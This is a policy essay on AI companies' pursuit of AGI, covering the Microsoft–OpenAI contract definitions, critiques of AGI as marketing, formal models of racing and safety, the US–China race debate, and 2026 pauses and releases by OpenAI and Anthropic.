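The figure probably came from the investors' terms rather than from a theory of intelligence. OpenAI had capped how much its investors could make. California Insider reported from the trial that a January 2023 Microsoft board memo gave a target return of $92 billion on Microsoft's $13 billion investment. From 2025 that target would grow by 20% a year on top of inflation, which would more than double it within four years. A model could therefore have met the charter's definition but failed the financial one because it cost too much to run at a profit. A narrow product that sold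 extremely well might have met the financial definition.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, which could previously make one alone (Microsoft, 2025). Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which was due to expire in 2030 anyway. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models that came after AGI. Microsoft would therefore have lost less from a declaration than under the old contract.

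The same agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. Suleyman announced his superintelligence team less than two weeks later. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before AGI was declared, its models had to stay below a computing limit well above the size of the largest systems then in use.

The panel apparently never had to make a ruling. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would last until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison inferred that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that the companies had removed it. They had renegotiated because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through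 Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would breach their contract. When OpenAI said in September that GPT-6 Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, the statement did not need a panel's agreement or change any payments.

AGI may still be a condition in another contract, Amazon's investment in OpenAI. Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes, in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI*, reported in February 2026 on terms that were still under negotiation. Amazon would invest $15 billion at once, and $35 billion more if OpenAI went public or reached AGI, according to The Standard. GeekWire found in the later filings that a public offering would oblige Amazon to buy its remaining shares, as would a "Mandatory Funding Event". What that event is remains hidden in the public version of the filing, so it might be AGI or a sales target.

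### Whether AGI is a sales pitch

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, sees talk of AGI largely as a way to win money and political favour. In *The AGI Mythology*, it argues that companies promise a technology that will cure diseases and fix the climate, and keep the promise too vague to disprove. According to the institute, the promise makes enormous data centres look necessary and objections about jobs, energy or monopoly look small, and it distracts investors from the lack of proven profits.

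The Microsoft contracts support part of this argument, since their definition of AGI was based first on work, then on profits, then on a panel's judgement, and was finally dropped. In early 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to declare their own AGI milestones. AGI also features in lobbying. OpenAI (2026) opened its June public policy agenda with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. The point about profits has become weaker, because Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit in the first half of 2026.

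The sums that companies are risking are only partly convincing as evidence against the critique. OpenAI spends about twice what it earns, and Anthropic has promised suppliers some $900 billion. Altman admitted in his principles that buying huge amounts of compute on relatively small revenue looks "weird", and attributed the purchases to his belief in universal prosperity. But much of the money belongs to investors, and a story about AGI helps attract it. An executive could doubt that AGI is near and still find it profitable to borrow and build.

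The companies' early history is harder to explain as marketing. DeepMind's founders chose their goal in 2010, when talk of AGI was more likely to put investors off, and OpenAI wrote its charter when it had nothing to sell. In 2019, Microsoft accepted that it could lose valuable rights if OpenAI built AGI, a term the two companies would have had little reason to negotiate if both saw AGI as a slogan. The founders probably meant what they said and also learned that saying it was useful. AI Now's explanation is more plausible for Amazon and Microsoft, which adopted the language after it had become fashionable.

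### Other routes and other goals

Some researchers share the ambition but think the leading companies have chosen the wrong method. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. LeCun argues that a language model learns mostly from text, which leaves out much of what an animal or a child knows about the physical world. He wants to build *world models*, which learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions. His design predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and omits unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. A system could then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions.

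LeCun also rejects the term AGI, because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. But he is trying to build machines with human-level abilities, so he mainly disagrees about how to do it. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are evidence against the strongest form of his view, that language models cannot plan in new situations. The results provide little evidence about robots, or about acting in a physical world that has no fixed rules.

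In March 2025 many researchers shared LeCun's doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, and 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey came before the advances of the following twenty months, so a new one might well find fewer doubters.

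The panel also asked what researchers want, which depends less on the state of the technology. Asked to choose, 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, which 23% preferred. Unlike the companies, then, most of these researchers would not make AGI the priority. But 70% opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control such systems. If private companies did develop AGI, 82% thought it should be publicly owned.

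Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, have since gone further. In October 2025 they signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The statement doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree. While LeCun wants a different route to human-level AI, Bengio has founded a nonprofit laboratory, LawZero, to instead build an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

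### Plans for making it safe

A company that believes it is building AGI ought to have a plan for controlling it. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, has outside experts grade the companies on this and other aspects of safety. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index does not cover Microsoft or Amazon.

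The companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for preventing advanced AI from escaping human control or causing a catastrophe on that scale. No company scored above a C−, and most got a D or lower. The grades were slightly better than in December 2025, when no company scored above a D and five of the eight failed, as The Independent reported. The reviewers recognised some constructive efforts, such as Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring, but judged them "entirely inadequate". They also doubted that reading a model's reasoning or examining its internal workings would be enough, since detecting dangerous behaviour does not prevent it.

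The criticisms of individual companies are more informative than the grades. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear whether anyone but senior executives can halt a release. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published no safety framework and leave safety to the Chinese government, which the reviewers called "complete passivity". Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. In some cases, they had made a pause depend on what competitors did.

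The institute campaigns in this debate, and one of the reviewers, Stuart Russell, is among the best-known critics of the companies' approach. The panel also includes governance experts from Oxford and Beijing, and the final grades average the reviewers' separate judgements. Still, the existential safety grades reflect informed opinion about plans that no one has tested. The evidence also predates OpenAI's pauses later in 2026.

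Altman and Pachocki wrote that researchers will need AI systems working alongside them to make enough progress on *alignment*, the problem of making AI act as people intend. The automated researcher is thus both OpenAI's first goal and part of its safety plan. If it speeds up work on capabilities more than work on alignment, it will widen the gap between the two that it is supposed to close. Altman and Pachocki acknowledge that faster progress makes human judgement and public coordination more important. They want an international body that could slow development when necessary, but none exists.

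Even if alignment were solved, people would still have to decide what to do with a superintelligence that obeyed them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the growing number of people in late 2026 who said they did not want to hand the future over to AI. But he wrote in *AI #197* that rejecting a handover "is not a plan", because there would be strong pressure for a handover once superintelligence existed. He argued that if nobody can devise a good plan even for an aligned superintelligence, it makes little sense to keep trying to build one.

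## Whether the competition between them is a race

Companies can share a goal and compete hard for customers without racing. In an ordinary market, the second-place company still makes money, and a company that releases a product six months late loses only some sales. A race also has a prize that only the first to arrive wins, and each entrant gives up some safety to arrive sooner.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define a company or country as racing to AGI if it makes its decisions about frontier AI mainly to speed up and get there before the others. They add that a race needs a clear end point, which is why nobody talks about a GDP race. The only end point they find plausible is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology so large that whoever holds it could dominate everyone else.

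Nothing in today's AI market looks like that prize. OpenAI and Anthropic both take in billions of dollars a quarter, and investors expect the leading company to keep changing. The companies may still expect a prize later. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that once AI can do the work of a company's own researchers, the company furthest ahead can use it to extend its lead. Such a company would also have a reason to keep its best models to itself.

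Anthropic once made a similar prediction in a pitch to investors, first reported by TechCrunch. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the pitch as saying that whoever trained the best models of 2025–26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards. No company had pulled away by late 2026, when the leaders were weeks apart and open-weight models were only months behind. But a company that believes it could gain such a lead has a reason to race, whether or not that belief is correct.

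### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how racing affects precautions. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.4 has a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of disaster.

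The third quantity is *enmity*, *e*, which measures how much a team minds another team winning. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, so *e* is also what a team gains by coming first instead of a rival. When *e* is 1, a team finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, so they have no reason to race and all choose complete safety.

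Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Once the leader has chosen a safety level *s*, the follower has two options:

- It can hold back and let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*, so its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can undercut the leader. To get the higher score it must make up the whole of the lead by dropping precautions, so its safety level has to be just below *s* − Δ. That is also its expected payoff.

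Undercutting is worthwhile only if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1. It can't go higher because the follower's safety level is exactly *s* − Δ, and the follower would win if the leader added any more precautions. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and explain that, at that level, the follower's gain from winning does not make up for the extra risk.

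With a lead of 0.2, the follower's payoffs are as follows.

| Leader's safety level | Follower undercuts | Follower holds back, enmity 0.5 | Follower holds back, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Cannot win | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | Just under 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Just under 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

At an enmity of 0.5, the follower holds back as long as the leader's safety level is no higher than 0.4, which is 0.2 ÷ 0.5. At that level, the chance of disaster is 60%. At an enmity of 1, the follower gets nothing from holding back, so it undercuts whenever it can. The leader then has to lower its safety level to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%. The same team wins with the same lead in both cases, and only how much the follower minds losing has changed.

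Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average chance of disaster when teams' capabilities are random, spread evenly between 0 and 1. At an enmity of 1, the chance is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. At an enmity of 0.5, it is 42% and 67%. The chance rises with more teams because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability.

Their most surprising result is that disaster can be less likely when teams know less. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster with two teams falls from 67% to 50% at an enmity of 1, and from 42% to zero at 0.5. A leader that knows a rival is right behind it takes almost no precautions, while one that knows nothing takes at least moderate precautions. AI companies today know a good deal about each other, since they publish benchmark scores and sell their models to anyone, including competitors.

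The model makes the strong assumptions that all the teams agree on how dangerous the technology is, that they choose a safety level only once, and that every precaution slows a team down. In practice, some precautions also help to sell a product. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, accepts that companies may profit from safety if customers demand it or if they fear expensive regulation, but he expects fierce competition to weaken that incentive.

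### How much speed competition adds

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much faster competing companies develop AI than they would under a common rule. The model covers a *takeoff period*, from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical companies each choose what share of their compute to spend on making models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

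More research ends the period sooner but leaves less time to learn about safety before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, the companies compete for a commercial prize, and each month of lead improves a company's odds of winning it. With Gan's settings, a company that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with about 33% if all three finish together.

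Gan then calculates how much danger a month's delay must remove before a company will accept the delay, and calls this amount the *hurdle*. Under a rule that binds everyone, the hurdle is just the cost of receiving the money a month later, which Gan sets at 0.25%. A company deciding alone has a higher hurdle for two reasons. A catastrophe would destroy three companies' stakes, but each company counts only its own, which triples the 0.25% to 0.75%. Delay also lets rivals get ahead, which adds another 7.5 percentage points.

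The hurdle is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly cost of waiting, *κ* measures how strongly a head start affects the odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. Gan's numbers give a hurdle of 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%. The *racing wedge* is the gap between this hurdle and the hurdle under a common rule, here 8 percentage points.

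| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to the common-rule pace, two respond | 0.06% and 35% | Differs by company | 57% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

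Restraint by one company achieves about 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three. Its rivals slow down too, but only from 50% to 35%. Companies that feel safer go faster, which offsets some of the benefit of extra safety work. If all three raise their safety research from 5% to 25% of compute, they also raise capability research to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, in which companies promised audits but no limit on pace, to have little effect on speed.

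In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe rises as more companies compete. With two companies, they devote 11% of their compute to capability research and the risk is 53%. With four, they devote 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk is 81%. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each new company instead adds its own danger, individual companies may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five companies.

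The racing figures in the table's first row are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, assumed that racing companies would use half their compute for research, and then set *κ* to produce that pace. The model can therefore show only what would follow if companies were racing, not whether they are or how fast.

Some of these results depend on how dangerous AI is. When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, racing adds 21 percentage points of risk compared with a common rule, instead of 69. The prize also explains less of this gap, 44% instead of 65%. Each of these shares is the average of two estimates, one that removes the prize before making companies count the full danger and one that removes it after.

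If the risk is below about 12%, no value of *κ* gives the assumed pace. Gan's formula implies that companies would then go at least that fast even with no prize, because waiting costs money and each company ignores its rivals' losses. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%, though Gan notes that the estimate should be higher if one already assumes a full-speed takeoff. Executives who think the danger is small might therefore develop AI very fast without racing anyone, so speed alone is poor evidence of a race.

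Openness can slow a race or make it more dangerous, depending on what the companies share. In Gan's model, companies that publish every finding at once slow to the common-rule pace, because nobody can get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous. Knowing that a rival is close behind encourages a company to hurry, but it has no reason to hurry if it already has all the rival's methods. Real open-weight releases come late and leave out much of the research, so they fall far short of the immediate, complete publication in Gan's model.

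### What the companies have done

Both models assume a race, so the evidence for one has to come from the companies' behaviour. In a February 2025 memo reported by The New York Times, Sergey Brin, who co-founded Google, told staff working on its Gemini models that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot". He called 60 hours a week the sweet spot for productivity and recommended coming to the office at least every weekday. According to The Verge, he also complained that Google's products had too many filters.

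The memo fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition well, since Brin gave beating competitors to AGI as the reason to work harder. It is weaker evidence that Google gave up safety. Longer hours don't in themselves mean fewer precautions, and the filters he disliked mostly stop a chatbot from answering users, which has little to do with keeping control of a very capable system. Brin also doesn't run Google DeepMind, although his views are influential there.

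Anthropic's conduct in September 2026 is harder to interpret. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must improve AI more slowly. Later that month Reuters reported that the company was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra already accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by the payments company Ramp, compared with 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Some investors had doubts about Anthropic shortly before its planned public share offering.

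The reported discussions concerned customers, investors and profits, and could have taken place in any competitive industry. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic was evaluating the new model's safety as part of the decision. Releasing a finished model is different from training a more capable one, although sales pay for the next round of training.

Amodei's essay and the possible release are consistent if he believes he is in the situation Gan describes. A company in that situation would gain from a rule that slowed everyone, but if it slowed down alone, it would lose customers and reduce the danger only a little. It can sincerely ask for the rule and keep competing until it gets one. A company that only wanted to look responsible would do the same, so the episode doesn't reveal Anthropic's motives.

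The companies' safety policies are better evidence that rivalry affects precautions, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. OpenAI foresaw this problem in its 2018 charter, where it promised to help a careful rival, saying it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

The companies also cooperate in ways that all-out racers would not. Felstead describes the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share some safety information and pay for outside research. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Agreeing to pause development could be legally risky, because competition authorities might treat it as an illegal agreement to restrict output. Felstead thinks that even an unfounded fear of prosecution could deter companies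 from cooperating, and he wants Congress or regulators to clarify what cooperation is allowed.

On this evidence, the leading American companies are in a race, though a restrained one. Some of their leaders believe that reaching AGI first matters a great deal, and several companies have let competitors' behaviour influence their safety commitments. But the companies still test their models before release and share some of what they learn about safety. Outsiders can't measure how much more careful they would be without competition.

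### The case that no race is under way

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no one was in a race to AGI. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers moved freely between companies and countries, and many leading models were open-weight. They said that in a real race, competitors would guard their staff and models, and governments would fund the work.

Their evidence is stronger against a race between countries, their main subject, than against one between companies. A company can race with investors' money, and Meta's enormous pay offers to researchers are a sign of competition even though they keep people moving between companies. Open-weight models come largely from companies that are behind and want to attract users. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies had also begun to keep their best models to themselves by May 2026.

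More importantly, they argue that belief in a race can start one. Supporters of racing see the situation as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give one side's payoffs as follows, then revise two of them.

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
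| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

They lower the payoff when both sides race because rushed development makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including nuclear war and loss of control. They also lower the payoff for racing alone because they doubt that the winner would dominate. A rival could steal the leading model or sabotage its data centre, and a small lead might not be decisive. After these changes, racing is no longer the better choice if the other side holds back.

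On these numbers, racing gives the same payoff as holding back if the other side holds back (3 against 3) and a better one if the other side races (1 against 0), so a government unsure of its rival's intentions would still choose to race. The paper's case depends on its further claim that a country can change what its rival does. It argues that racing convinces the rival that it must race too, while treaties, inspections and the threat of sanctions can make holding back safer. It also stresses that the numbers only show the order of preference, so if the payoff from racing alone were slightly lower, holding back would become the best reply to restraint.

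### Whether China is in it

American companies often justify their speed by pointing to China. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the story of a US–China race for dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He writes that the actual race is "between predominantly US-headquartered companies". Amadori and colleagues, who work for Conjecture and ControlAI, cite his view in their conclusion.

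Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, set out the evidence in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China. They write that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority and want AI mainly to modernise the economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

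Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the Chinese government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It also hasn't pooled the country's scarce chips into one project, as a serious attempt to build AGI would require.

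The article also describes how American companies have used the story. According to The New Yorker, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In its 2025 proposals for US policy, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to argue for faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules.

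These sources are not independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the Transformer article draws on a paper he co-wrote with its author. The Chinese policy documents are more persuasive than the number of people repeating the argument, but they only show what the government has announced. DeepSeek and Alibaba say they are trying to build AGI, and a company can pursue that goal even if its government doesn't. Chinese companies may be in the same race but moving more slowly because they have so little computing power.

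People who say China must not build AGI first can accept much of this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the Chinese leadership to join the race once it realised what AGI could do. He thought a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI began to improve itself quickly. He has since started an investment fund that profits from spending on chips and energy, so he has a financial interest in the argument, though that doesn't make him wrong.

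Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argues that powerful AI would let the Chinese Communist Party carry out surveillance and repression without needing people to do the work. Its example is Anthropic's own model Mythos Preview, which can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic writes, the party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone could prepare. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports and on the copying of American models, to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

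Anthropic writes of a race with China, but warns that the word can wrongly suggest a finish line after which one side has won for good. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the same point, but concludes that building superintelligence first would be worth much less than Aschenbrenner supposes unless the advantage were decisive at once. It argues that if American companies built superintelligence, Chinese companies would probably do so soon afterwards, as other countries followed with the atomic bomb.

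Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticises Anthropic's assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He doubts that armies could use new AI abilities within weeks, as Anthropic expects. Electricity took decades to change how armies worked, and China has been slower than the United States to adopt technologies such as cloud computing. History is a weaker guide here than Ding suggests, because AI, unlike electricity, could help to design its own successor. He acknowledges that self-improving AI might spread faster, but expects organisations to need time to adapt to it.

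Ding also questions Anthropic's claim that a close contest with China would make companies less careful. He cites Armstrong and colleagues, who found that adding teams can sometimes reduce the danger. But that result applies only when each team knows its own capability and not the others'. The leading companies' capabilities are largely public, and in that case the model supports Anthropic's claim, because a longer lead always lets the leader take more care, up to the model's maximum level of safety.

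It gives less support to Anthropic's remedy. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation also works for each rival separately, so the leader's safety depends on whichever rival has the smallest lead-to-enmity ratio. Suppose an American rival is one month behind the leader and a Chinese one is six months behind. The leader's safety depends on the American rival unless that rival's enmity is less than a sixth of the Chinese company's. In that case, increasing the lead over China to 24 months would make the leader no safer, because the American rival would still be only a month behind. The longer lead would help only if the American companies agreed to use the time for safety or their government required them to.

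## What limits the speed of development, and where companies have slowed down

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work for safety reasons, and both kept releasing stronger models. Whether they were still going "as fast as possible" depends on what the phrase means.

### Three readings of the phrase

| "As fast as possible" means | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
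| The physical maximum | Work stops only for lack of chips, power or people | A voluntary delay, or staff and chips moved away from capability research |
| The most that a company's resources and own safety rules allow | Work stops when a rule requires it, and at no other time | A pause that no rule required, or a broken rule |
| Faster than the company would go without rivals | Decisions that executives blame on competitors, and safety pledges that depend on them | A company that keeps the same pace whether or not a rival is close |

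No developer is moving as fast as physically possible, because all of them use some of their chips to serve customers. This is weak evidence against the claim, since customers' payments help buy the next chips. A company that turned its customers away would go faster for a few months and then more slowly. A voluntary pause is stronger evidence against the claim because it delays research without bringing in money to fund more.

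Testing a company against its own safety rules is harder, because the company writes the rules and can change them to allow almost any speed. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with published goals and grades itself on them, as the technology blog Tech Trenches recounts in *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

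The change is better evidence of pressure from rivals. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He also argued that one company pausing doesn't make the world safer if the rest of the industry keeps moving fast. He may well be right, but both arguments for the change depend on Anthropic having competitors.

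Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would develop AI if OpenAI did not exist, and in models of racing, much of the answer comes from the assumptions. The evidence has to come from remarks like Kaplan's and from what companies do when they would lose customers by delaying.

### What sets the pace

The supply of chips grew quickly at first because the factories already existed. Before ChatGPT, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch production to AI. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). That is nearly fivefold a year, whereas Epoch AI found that capacity tripled in 2025. Either the two estimates count different things, or growth had slowed once manufacturers had switched the production that was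 easy to convert.

Chips also need electricity. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so another million would need about 1.1 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer chips do more computation per watt, but a company can usually order chips faster than a utility can connect that much power.

How long a training run takes depends on its size and on how many chips the company can use. A run of 10²⁷ operations would be ten times the top of Aguirre's range for the models of early 2025. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large run might get 40% of that from each chip. With 100,000 of these chips the run would take about 290 days, and with 400,000 about 72. Better methods keep appearing, so few companies would wait most of a year, and a developer short of chips is more likely to train a smaller model. Refining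 and testing the model take more time, and much of that work can't begin until pretraining ends.

The same chips must also serve customers and run experiments. Brockman said that OpenAI lacked the compute even for its two highest priorities, so any new product competes with research. But a company that neglects its products soon has less money to spend. Anthropic's revenue is tied to its new models, according to *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS that drew on Reuters' reading of the company's share prospectus. Two customers supplied almost a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and many of its largest customers have no long-term contract.

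Skilled staff are also scarce, so OpenAI and Anthropic have had to take engineers off other work to strengthen security. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security work, Brockman said, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams.

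### AI's share of AI research

AI now does some of the research, which eases the shortage of staff but not of chips or power. Anthropic described the trend in a June 2026 paper. Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, could reliably complete tasks that take a person four minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take 12 hours, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. Anthropic also warned that bottlenecks could slow progress, citing Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole process can speed up.

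A company's AI can write nearly all its code while speeding up its research much less, because research also includes other steps, such as waiting for experiments to finish. If AI does a share *p* of the work *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*). For example, if writing code is half of AI research and AI makes it ten times faster, research speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the pace, because the other half would take as long as before. If AI did 90% of the work ten times faster, research would speed up by a factor of about 5.3.

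Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. He thought this was mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. In November, OpenAI also reported steep improvement in its pretraining results during 2026, but it attributed this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. It said AI had still made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models.

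Both accounts may be right, since Amodei was writing about capabilities in general and OpenAI about pretraining. OpenAI's is a little more persuasive because it weakens the company's own case for shared limits. OpenAI argued that limits were needed because automated research might soon speed up progress, and that argument would have been stronger if automation had already caused most of the acceleration.

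Anthropic wants to slow this loop but also depends on it commercially. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, its core business plan. He reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. This supports the third reading, because Anthropic told investors that competition is a reason to automate its own research.

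### The year's releases and slowdowns

OpenAI and Anthropic announced the year's main slowdowns, which fell between major releases.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Release | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic | | Holds back Mythos |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | |
| From late July | Anthropic | | Pauses some training and hacking tests |
| August | OpenAI | | Pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
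| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI | | Pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | |
| Around the end of September | OpenAI | | Calls off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | |
| November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | |
| November–January 2027 | Anthropic | | Delays its next pretraining run |

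Other companies also kept releasing models. Moonshot and Mistral launched large ones in October, and Amazon followed on 1 December. According to a Washington Post report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release advanced models despite the calls to slow down.

Releases only partly reflect the speed of development. A company that holds back a finished model can still use it for research, and a delay in pretraining may not affect customers for many months.

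### Mythos and the summer pauses

Anthropic had the longest delay. In October Amodei wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It topped every major benchmark, The Next Web reported. If Anthropic had much the same model in February, it was months ahead and chose not to profit from that lead.

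That counts against the idea that Anthropic puts its products on sale as fast as it can, but it is weaker evidence about the speed of research. If Anthropic's own researchers could use Mythos during those months, holding it back reduced sales without necessarily delaying Mythos's successor.

Four days before it released Fable 5, Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown among the leading developers but did not offer to slow down alone. Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

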